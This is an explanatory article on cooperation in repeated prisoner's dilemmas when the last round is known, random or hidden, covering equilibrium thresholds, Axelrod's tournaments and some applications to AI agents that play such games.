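# Cooperation Among AI Agents in Repeated Games When the Last Round Is Hidden

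## Why defection is rational in a single game and in a game with a known end

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long used it to study when self-interested parties will cooperate, and computer scientists now use it to study the same question in AI agents. Some of these agents are learning algorithms that adjust their moves based on the points they earn. Others, called language-model agents, are large language models that receive the rules and the history of play as text and return a move.

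Two players who meet only once do best by defecting. If they meet a hundred times and know that the hundredth meeting is the last, there is an argument for defecting every time. That argument starts from the last round, so it can't be made if neither player knows which round is last. Hiding the end may therefore leave room for cooperation, though how much depends on what the players do know about when the game will end.

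### A single meeting

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told Stanford psychologists in 1950. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they fare worse than if both had stayed silent. Staying silent counts as cooperation and confessing as defection. The game doesn't need a crime. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Steven Kuhn gives the example of two people who each own a cap in the colour the other wants and must each decide whether to hand it over.

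In the payoff table below, the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, and the second to the player who chooses the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff of cooperating with a defector (0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated games, theorists usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here 3 exceeds 2.5, so two players earn more by cooperating throughout than by taking turns exploiting each other.

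If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects to earn 1 + p more points by defecting than by cooperating, which is positive for every p. She can work this out from her own payoffs alone, without knowing the other's payoffs or assuming that the other is rational.

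Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation, but neither can reach it by changing only their own strategy.

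The payoffs in the table are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player that might lead a decent person to cooperate. If each player valued the other's points as much as her own, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each and defecting on a cooperator only 5. Cooperation would then be the dominant choice, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The conflict does not require selfishness, however. Kuhn points out that two players who rationally pursue any goals, even noble ones, can end up worse off by those goals than if they had not pursued them rationally. For a language model, the points in a prompt may differ from what training has disposed it to pursue. A model that cooperates in a single game may therefore have misread its incentives or may have other ones, although recent models mostly defect in single games.

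### When the players are copies

The dominance argument compares a player's two options while holding the other player's choice fixed. Many have doubted that this is legitimate when the players think alike, and the doubt is hard to dismiss when they are two copies of one program. If both copies must return the same move, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 cannot occur. Each copy gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperation looks like the obvious choice. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a version of this reasoning superrationality. His superrational players assume that anyone else who reasons as well as they do will reach the same answer, so they choose the answer that is best if all of them choose it.

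The copies need not be perfect. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same move as oneself, whether that move is to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is greater than 5/7, about 71 per cent. A player following evidential decision theory would calculate this way, evaluating each option using the probabilities that apply given that the player has chosen it.

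Causal decision theorists reject the calculation because one copy's move does not cause the other's. The other copy will cooperate or defect regardless of what the player does, and defecting earns more in either case. In their view, the expected payoff of each option should be calculated from the probabilities of what the other copy would do if the player chose that option. When neither player can influence the other, these probabilities are the same for both options, so the dominance argument for defecting still applies.

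The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces this kind of choice, because cooperating puts the million in the other player's box, while defecting gains the defector an extra thousand. Others have replied that the puzzles differ in important ways. Kuhn surveys decades of increasingly formal work on the question and finds that each side still has committed supporters. He also mentions that real twins cooperate more than strangers do, though apparently not because they reason this way.

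An advocate of the copies argument can say that two players who follow it get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist can agree and say this is a good reason to be a copy of a cooperative program, or to build one, but that what a program already running should choose is a separate question. The philosopher Peter Danielson took up the question of which program to build. He wrote programs that could read and run one another before moving, and built one that cooperated with itself and defected against a program that always defected. A risk of this approach is that two programs may each wait to find out what the other will do and never move.

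For language models, the value of q is an empirical question. Two copies of a model can return different moves to the same prompt if their words are sampled at random, and two copies with different instructions may have less in common than their shared origin suggests. If the copies argument is sound and q is high, the argument supports cooperation in the last round as much as in any other, so there is no need to hide which round is last. The usual theory of repeated games instead assumes that each player's choice is independent of the other's, which makes the last round a problem.

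### Repeating the game

In a repeated game, the same two players play the same game several times. Each sees what both did in earlier rounds, and each player's total is the sum of their payoffs across all rounds. A strategy specifies a move for every history that could arise, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. In a game of three rounds, there is one possible history before the first round, four before the second and sixteen before the third. A strategy must specify 21 moves, so there are 2²¹ possible strategies, or just over two million.

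Two strategies for the repeated game are tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Both make later moves depend on earlier ones, so the simple dominance argument fails. Against grim trigger over three rounds, a player who always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, one who always cooperates earns 9, and one who cooperates twice and then defects earns 11. Constant defection is the worst of these three plans against grim trigger but the best of them against an opponent who always defects, so no single plan is best against every opponent. In a note to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) writes that defection dominates when the game is played once but not when it is repeated.

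Nash equilibrium is also a weaker test in a repeated game than in a single one, because it tests only the moves that occur. For example, a player in a three-round game might plan to defect in every round, except that she would cooperate in round three if she had cooperated in rounds one and two. If her opponent always defects, both players defect in every round and earn 3 each, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Their strategies are a Nash equilibrium, even though her plan to cooperate in the last round is a mistake, since nothing can reward cooperation there. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, to exclude such plans. It requires the players' strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, whether or not play gets there. Promises and threats then count only if a player would have reason to carry them out when the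 time came.

### Working back from a known last round

Backward induction solves a game from its last round to its first, treating play in later rounds as already settled. Suppose both players know the game has exactly three rounds.

In round three, the last round, the players can't change the points they already have, and no later round can reward or punish what they do. They therefore face a single prisoner's dilemma, whatever happened earlier, and both defect and get 1 point each. In round two, each player can count on that 1 point from round three whatever they do now. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change which choice scores higher, so both defect again. In round one, each can count on 2 further points, so both defect there too. The table gives a player's total from each round onward.

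| Round | Points to come later | If the other cooperates: cooperate or defect | If the other defects: cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |

Each player finishes with 3 points instead of the 9 they would have earned if both had always cooperated. Over a hundred rounds the totals are 100 and 300, and the same reasoning applies. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect in every round, whatever happened earlier.

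Cooperation also fails under the weaker standard, Nash equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium, both players defect in the last round they actually reach. If anyone is supposed to cooperate before then, the player who does so in the latest such round expects 1 point from each round after it. She could defect in that round and every later one and still be sure of at least 1 point from each later round, so cooperating gains her nothing. Nash equilibrium allows mistakes only in situations that play never reaches.

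This argument requires players to know more in earlier rounds than in later ones. In the last round, a player needs to know only her own payoffs and that no round follows. Defection is dominant there, so the other player's beliefs don't matter. In round two of a three-round game, she must expect the other to defect in round three no matter what happens now, so she must believe that the other is rational and also knows that round three is the last. In round one, she must expect defection in round two as well, so she must believe that the other believes these things about her. Each extra round adds a layer of belief about belief, so the first move of a hundred-round game requires 99 layers. Game theorists usually assume all the layers at once by assuming common knowledge: both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The number of rounds must also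 be common knowledge.

The argument also requires players to keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. If two players have somehow cooperated for fifty rounds, under backward induction each must still be certain that the other will defect in round 51. Critics doubt that rational players would go on expecting this. Sobel, in *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), answered that the paradox returns if one reads the assumptions subjunctively, so that they cover what the players would do and believe even at points they never reach. Sobel added that the paradox has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. Other philosophers object that if a rational player could unsettle the other's certainty by cooperating, and so bring about mutual cooperation for most of the game, then the assumptions imply both that she should defect throughout and that she would do better if she did not.

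In a long game, a small doubt that the other player will always defect can make cooperation rational. Suppose a player assigns probability ε to the other playing grim trigger and otherwise expects constant defection. She could cooperate until the last round and then defect, switching earlier only if the other player defects. Over a hundred rounds, this plan earns 302 against grim trigger and 99 against a constant defector, while defecting from the start earns 104 and 100. The plan has the higher expected payoff when ε exceeds 1/199, or about 0.5%. In a three-round game, ε would have to exceed 1/5.

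This calculation takes the opponent's behaviour as given. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues let both players respond to each other. They showed that if one or both rational players think there is some chance that the other plays tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which defection occurs only close to the end. Kuhn, who reviews this work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it only slightly reassuring, because equilibria with very little cooperation exist under the same conditions and the cooperation results from the players' incomplete knowledge. Still, the result means that a known last round rules out cooperation only between players who are very sure of each other's rationality, and two language-model agents might well not be.

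### The 1950 trial at RAND

Evidence against the prediction of constant defection appeared before the game was named the prisoner's dilemma. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds. The players could communicate only through their moves, and the payoffs favoured Williams. Roth reports that constant defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams $0.50, while constant cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65.

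According to Stanford University's course page *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. In an anecdote retold by Rosser (2013), the mathematician tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

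Flood and Dresher read the result as evidence against the idea that people settle on Nash equilibria. They thought a rule of splitting the difference explained it better. John Nash, who had introduced the equilibrium concept, saw their draft and disagreed. He argued that the hundred rounds were one large game with many moves, and that constant defection was its only exact equilibrium. But he noticed that a pair of what are now called grim-trigger strategies came "very nearly" to an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two grim-trigger players earn 300 points each over a hundred rounds, and either could gain at most 2 more by deviating, which they would do by defecting in the last round. Nash thought people could not be expected to reason back through a hundred steps, so they would play roughly as if the game had no known end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". Flood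 and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

An experiment with one pair of players playing for pennies cannot settle who was right, though Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same mixture of partial cooperation and lost earnings many times. Nash observed that a pair of grim-trigger strategies is only an approximate equilibrium when the players know the game will last a hundred rounds, but is an exact one in a game with "an indeterminate stop point".

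### Three ways of ending a game

An indeterminate stop point can mean more than one thing, and both theory and experiment depend on which.

Under a **known horizon**, the organiser tells both players the exact number of rounds, such as ten, so they can use backward induction starting from the last round.

Under a **random ending**, the game continues after each round with a probability that the players know, such as 90 per cent. This is the continuation probability, δ, and the stopping probability is 1 − δ. No round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no known final round to start from. Expected later rounds can then influence a player's choice now, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. Whether this influence is strong enough to support cooperation depends on δ and the payoffs.

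Under a **hidden horizon**, the organiser fixes the number of rounds (the horizon) in advance, as under a known horizon, but does not tell the players what it is. The instructions might say only, "You will play several rounds." A game with a hidden horizon and a game with a random ending might both last ten rounds and offer the same moves. In the tenth round, a player under the random ending knows the chance of an eleventh, while a player under the hidden horizon has to guess it from the wording of the instructions, from earlier games or, if the player is a language model, from what it learned in training about how long such games tend to last.

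## How a chance of another round makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after every round of a prisoner's dilemma, the organiser rolls a ten-sided die and ends the game if it shows a 1. Both players know this rule, but neither knows which round will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it. A player can instead estimate how much the later rounds are worth to her, and so whether she would lose more in those rounds by defecting now than she would gain.

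### How many rounds to expect

The die gives a continuation probability, δ, of 0.9. The first round is certain, the second takes place with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of rounds:

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ)

When δ, the chance of another round, is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. The average falls to four rounds when δ is 0.75 and one and a third when it is 0.25. Individual games vary widely. With δ at 0.9, one game in ten stops after a single round, and about one in three goes beyond the tenth.

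Each roll of the die is independent of the earlier ones, so a player in the tenth round can expect ten more rounds, counting the present one, just as she could in the first. When the number of rounds is known, fewer remain after each one. A random ending is easier to analyse because a defection that wouldn't raise her expected payoff from round one onward wouldn't raise it from round ten onward either, as long as the other player would respond in the same way.

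Economists call these games infinitely repeated, even though every real one ends. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, explain that the term refers to the theory, not to how experimenters run the games. In the theory, play goes on forever and the players discount later payoffs, so a point in the next round is worth only δ points now. A random ending leads to the same calculation because a point in a round that takes place with probability δ is worth δ points on average. A player who wants the highest expected total should therefore treat that point exactly like a discounted one.

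The political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that future payoffs count for less because people value them less than immediate ones, and because a relationship may end when someone moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt. He combined both reasons in a single weight. If a player values next round's points at 95 per cent of this round's, and the game continues with probability 0.9, the weight is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An impatient player therefore needs a higher chance of another round for cooperation to be worthwhile. The calculations below assume patient players, so δ is the continuation probability.

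### The threshold for grim trigger

If two grim-trigger players never defect, each earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round earns T in that round, but the other player then defects for the rest of the game. The best she can do from then on is to keep defecting and earn P each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

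R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. This is because defecting gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in each later round, so it raises the player's expected total only if the player expects fewer than one later round.

| δ | Expected rounds | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting |
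|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5 + 0.33 = 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 5 + 9 = 14 |

When the chance of another round is 0.9, defecting from the start cuts a player's expected total by more than half. When it is 0.25, defecting earns a third more than cooperating, because the game will probably end before the other player can retaliate.

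No strategy can lower this threshold. A player can always secure at least P in each round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. If that does not deter her, nothing else the other player does in later rounds will. Steady mutual cooperation is therefore impossible in equilibrium when δ is below 1/2.

The threat of permanent defection also meets Selten's stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, but only after a small change to grim trigger. Once both players are defecting for good, neither gains by cooperating alone, so each has reason to carry out the punishment. But grim trigger, as defined so far, responds only to the other player's defections. A player who had just defected for the first time would cooperate in the next round, even though she could be certain that the other would defect. Theorists fix this by having both players defect for good after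 either one defects.

Axelrod found a real case of cooperation between enemies in the trenches of the First World War. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and front-line soldiers often defied their own high commands by not shooting to kill, as long as the other side did the same. He argued that this restraint was possible because the units stayed in place, so each could expect to face the same opponents again.

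### Why tit-for-tat needs a higher chance of continuing

Tit-for-tat punishes a single defection with a single defection, which gives the other player an option that grim trigger does not. She can defect once, cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. In those two rounds she earns T and then S, when she could have earned R twice. From the third round on, her payoffs are the same either way. Cooperating is at least as good when

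R + δR ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 2/3.

When δ is 0.6, which is high enough for grim trigger, tit-for-tat deters constant defection but not occasional defection. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects 7.5 points and one who always defects expects 6.5. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation expects 7.7, and repeating this by defecting in every odd-numbered round raises the total to about 7.8. Steady cooperation does at least as well as all of these plans only when δ is at least 2/3. For two tit-for-tat players to be in equilibrium, δ must be at least as high as the thresholds for both constant and occasional defection. Which threshold is higher depends on the payoffs.

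Two tit-for-tat players with δ above 2/3 are in Nash equilibrium, but tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate fails Selten's test. If one player defects, tit-for-tat requires the other to defect in the next round, while the first player goes back to cooperating. Each then copies the other, so they take turns defecting, and the player who retaliated alternates between earning 5 and 0. If she ignored the defection instead, both would go back to earning 3 in every round. The steady 3 is worth more to her when δ is above 2/3, so a player patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would rather not carry out its punishment. This is also a practical problem, because players can defect by accident.

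### Many equilibria

Cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium at these thresholds, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is. A player who is certain that the other will always defect loses a point each round she cooperates and gains nothing from it later.

There are many other equilibria besides these two. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they call the result the folk theorem. James Friedman published a version in 1971 that covers any average payoffs the players can achieve by some pattern of moves, provided each player gets more than in a Nash equilibrium of the single game. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. The players follow the pattern, and if anyone departs from it, they play the single-game equilibrium from then on. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and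 Eric Maskin extended the theorem to payoffs that give each player more than the lowest level the others can hold her to, which in some games is below her payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the single game. The two limits are the same in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection gives each player 1 and a player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Anna cooperates in every round, while Ben cooperates in odd-numbered rounds and defects in even-numbered ones, and both will defect for good if either breaks the pattern. With δ at 0.9, Ben expects about 39.5 points and Anna about 15.8. Anna would expect 30 if they both always cooperated. But if she breaks the pattern she can expect at most 14, so she does better to keep to it, and the arrangement is an equilibrium.

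Some equilibria improve on mutual defection even when δ is too low for steady cooperation. With the standard payoffs, two players can take turns defecting in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4. The player who cooperates earns nothing in that round but gets 5 points in the next if the game continues. The players must settle who defects first. Dal Bó and Fréchette report only limited signs of turn-taking in experiments where the payoffs allowed it but ruled out steady cooperation.

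The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. The economist Jean Tirole called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin found it somewhat disappointing that the theory lacks sharp predictions. Economists have often dealt with this by assuming that players will settle on an equilibrium that is good for all of them. Others have looked for strategies that could resist invasion by rivals in an evolving population, and have found conditions under which such strategies must be cooperative.

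Axelrod drew the more cautious conclusion from the mathematics that a continuing chance of meeting again is necessary for cooperation to develop but not sufficient, because the best strategy still depends on the other player's. He gave the US Congress as an example of that chance growing. Turnover at each election was about 40 per cent in the first forty years of the republic and had fallen to 20 per cent or less by the time he wrote, so two members could expect to deal with each other for much longer. But whether a member should help a colleague still depended on whether the colleague was likely to return the favour.

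### When cooperation is the safer bet

The threshold of 1/2 applies when each player is sure the other is playing grim trigger. A player who knows nothing about her partner has to consider what she would lose by guessing wrong. The table shows her expected total when δ is 0.75 and her partner either plays grim trigger or always defects.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
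| **Play grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

Compared with always defecting, playing grim trigger gains 4 points if the partner does the same and loses 1 point if the partner always defects. It has the higher expected total if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is more than 1/5. That chance must exceed 1/17, about 6 per cent, when δ is 0.9, and about 69 per cent when δ is 0.55, even though 0.55 is still above the equilibrium threshold.

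John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between two equilibria under this kind of uncertainty. In a symmetric game with two strategies, a strategy is risk dominant if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to use either. For grim trigger to meet this test, what a player gains by cooperating with a grim-trigger partner must be at least what she loses by cooperating once with a constant defector:

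R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S

This simplifies to

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 3/5.

The risk-based threshold, unlike the equilibrium threshold, depends on S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If S falls from 0 to −3, the equilibrium threshold stays at 1/2, but the risk-based threshold rises from 3/5 to 3/4. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo criticised the usual models of business collusion for ignoring this payoff. They found a significant range of payoffs and discount factors for which cooperative equilibria exist but all fail the risk-dominance test.

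The two-strategy comparison leaves out tit-for-tat and the many other strategies a real partner might play, but other arguments support the same threshold. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives it from axioms about how players should select an equilibrium, and reports an experiment in which it predicted cooperation well. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) shows that passing the threshold also makes a less extreme strategy, called semi-grim, an equilibrium. Semi-grim cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and chooses at random when the players' last moves differed. The equilibrium survives small changes in the payoffs and some uncertainty about what the other player did.

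Dal Bó and Fréchette tested both thresholds on data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Participants played a series of repeated games, so they had time to learn. By the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14 per cent if it could not. For the risk-based threshold, the figures were 56 per cent in games that met it and 16 per cent in games that did not. In games that met the equilibrium threshold but not the risk-based one, people cooperated about as rarely as in single games. A δ of 0.55 would therefore allow cooperation in theory, but there would be little reason to expect it among strangers.

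Passing the risk-based threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. In two experiments with δ at 0.875, both above the threshold, 86 per cent of participants cooperated in one and about a third in the other, where the payoff from cooperating with a defector was much worse. Dal Bó and Fréchette also looked at how confident a player must be that the partner plays grim trigger before cooperating is worthwhile (1/5 in the table above). Among games that passed the threshold, people cooperated less as this required confidence rose.

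The equal odds in the definition of risk dominance are only a convention for players with no better information. A program that knows it plays grim trigger and has good reason to think its opponent is a copy of itself needs a δ only slightly above 1/2. Players who can talk before they start may also have better information. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a separate critical value for them and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

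### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod organised two computer tournaments that remain the best-known attempt to find out which strategies do well against a varied field. For the first, he invited game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and received fourteen. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every game lasted 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this in advance.

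If every program had followed backward induction, each would have defected throughout and scored 200 points a game. Anatol Rapoport won with tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which averaged 504. The eight highest-ranked programs all avoided defecting first until at least the last few rounds, and they scored about 600 points against one another, the total for constant cooperation. The other programs would all defect first earlier than that, and the best of them averaged 401. Some entrants exploited the known end, but Axelrod found that differences in tactics near the end had little effect on the scores. As in the earlier calculation for a hundred rounds, even a small chance of meeting a reciprocating partner is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for most of a long game.

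One entry, JOSS, played tit-for-tat but defected at random after 10 per cent of its opponent's cooperative moves. In its game against tit-for-tat, an unprovoked defection in round six set off alternating retaliation. A second one in round 25 left both programs defecting for the remaining 175 rounds. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but both programs scored less than half of what they could have earned by cooperating throughout.

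For the second tournament, Axelrod announced that each game would end at random, with a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. That makes δ 0.99654, far above every threshold in this section. He chose the figure so that half of all games would last longer than 200 rounds, and the expected length was about 289. In practice, though, he drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. He printed only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), and Knight and colleagues inferred from his reported average that the fifth was 156.

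Drawing the lengths beforehand made no difference to the entrants. If players know the distribution but not the length drawn from it, then at each round they reach, the chance of another is the same as if the organiser rolled a die after every move. The entrants knew the stopping probability, so they could calculate as they would under any random ending.

Tit-for-tat won again, this time against more than sixty programs. The two results are poor evidence about the effect of hiding the last round, since the same program won with and without a known end, and the fields differed in makeup as well as size. Entrants to the second tournament had read Axelrod's analysis of the first, and many designed programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it.

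Later work has made tit-for-tat's victories look less general. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which defected only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. He had sent it to the entrants as a sample, but nobody submitted it. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the first tournament in two stages, with the winners of three groups of five going on to a final. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) Across all the ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time and a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. Rapoport and his colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore an opponent. This ranking counts less against tit-for-tat than the first result does, since players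 who care only about beating each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving code for the second tournament running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate version of the same idea that could break out of mutual retaliation, won 31 per cent. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, which suits strategies that reciprocate. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program came sixteenth, ahead of tit-for-tat and all the other original entries. Strategies that researchers had trained by computer took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

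## When the number of rounds is fixed but the players do not know it

When the number of rounds is fixed but hidden, players can act only on what they believe about it. If they have watched the same organiser run twenty games of exactly ten rounds, hiding the number makes almost no difference, because they will reason backward from round ten anyway. If they have no idea what the number is, the game may look to them much like one with a random ending. Hiding the length therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation, and it is more useful to ask which beliefs about the length are enough to support it.

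### How many more rounds a player must expect

Suppose a player has reached some round with a partner who plays grim trigger, and she expects E more rounds after the current one. To find E, she averages the game lengths that are still possible, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, and subtracts the current round's number.

If she cooperates for the rest of the game, she expects R now and R in each further round. If she defects, she gets T now and P in each further round. Cooperating is at least as good when

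R + R × E ≥ T + P × E, or E ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so she must expect at least one more round. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, she would need to expect at least half a round more.

The random ending is a special case in which the game continues with probability δ after every round. E is then always δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold for grim trigger as before.

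Only the average number of further rounds, E, matters here, so a 1 per cent chance of a hundred further rounds has the same effect as the certainty of one. But the condition must hold in every round the players could reach, not just the first. This is easy to overlook when the ending is random, because E never changes. Under other beliefs, E can start high and fall, and whether steady cooperation is possible then depends on the round where E is lowest.

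### A game of 7 to 15 rounds

Suppose the organiser announces that the number in the envelope is between 7 and 15, with each number equally likely. The average length is 11, so in round one a player expects ten further rounds, ten times what she needs. Her estimate falls by one each round until it reaches 4 in round seven, then by half a round each time. It is 1 in round 13, which is just enough, and 0.5 in round 14.

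If the game reaches round 15, both players know that it is the last round, and both defect. In round 14 there is an even chance of a fifteenth round, but both players will defect in it whatever they do now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same is true in round 13, because both will defect in rounds 14 and 15. The estimate of one further round seemed enough to sustain cooperation in round 13 only because it assumed that the players would cooperate in those later rounds if neither had defected. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as it does when the players know the number of rounds, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect throughout.

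A player deciding whether to cooperate should count only the later rounds in which both players would otherwise cooperate. In the last round in which they could cooperate, no such rounds remain. Cooperation can't survive in equilibrium if there is such a last round, and there must be one if it is common knowledge that the game cannot go beyond some particular round.

The game may be very unlikely to reach the bound. Suppose the organiser rolls the ten-sided die after every round but has also announced that the game will stop at round 200 if it is still going. Fewer than one game in a billion would get that far, but round 200 is still a commonly known last possible round, so in theory cooperation unravels from there.

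A hidden length between 7 and 15 rounds supports cooperation better than an announced length of 11. Two grim-trigger players expect 33 points each in either game. When the length is known, one of them can gain 2 points by defecting in the last round. When it lies between 7 and 15, her best option is to defect in round 15, which one game in nine reaches, so she gains 0.22 points on average. Hiding the length therefore brings mutual grim trigger much closer to an equilibrium, in the sense of approximation Nash had in mind when he commented on the RAND trial. It is still not an exact equilibrium, but players who ignore a gain that small would cooperate.

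Philosophers have argued about whether any finite game with an unknown end must unravel in this way. Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, presented a model of such games in which cooperative equilibria do not emerge, and argued that this makes the cooperative equilibria in infinitely repeated games less significant. Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that his conclusion depends on a model that reduces to an ordinary finitely repeated game, and proposed one in which the endpoint is probabilistic.

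The fact that every real game ends is not enough reason to side with Carroll, because a player can be sure that a game will end without being able to name a round that it cannot pass. A game ended by the uncapped die, for example, is certain to end but could continue past any given round. Backward induction requires both players to start from a specific maximum number of rounds. Real players do have such a maximum, if only because people die and computers run out of memory. If two players had common knowledge of a maximum of a million rounds, the argument would apply to them, but they would have to reason through 999,999 layers of belief about each other. That seems a better reason to doubt the argument's relevance than claiming that no maximum exists.

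### Whether the end draws nearer

In the game of 7 to 15 rounds, the chance that the present round is the last rises from one in nine in round seven to certainty in round 15. With the die, it stays at one in ten. The chance can also fall as the game goes on. An organiser might run short games, which continue after each round with probability 0.25, and long games, which continue with probability 0.9. If the players start out thinking there is a 95 per cent chance that they are in a short game, each extra round is evidence that they are in a long one, so the chance that the present round is the last falls.

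| Round reached | Further rounds expected: length 7 to 15 | Further rounds expected: die with δ = 0.9 | Further rounds expected: probably short, possibly long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 13 | 1 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 9 | 9.0 |

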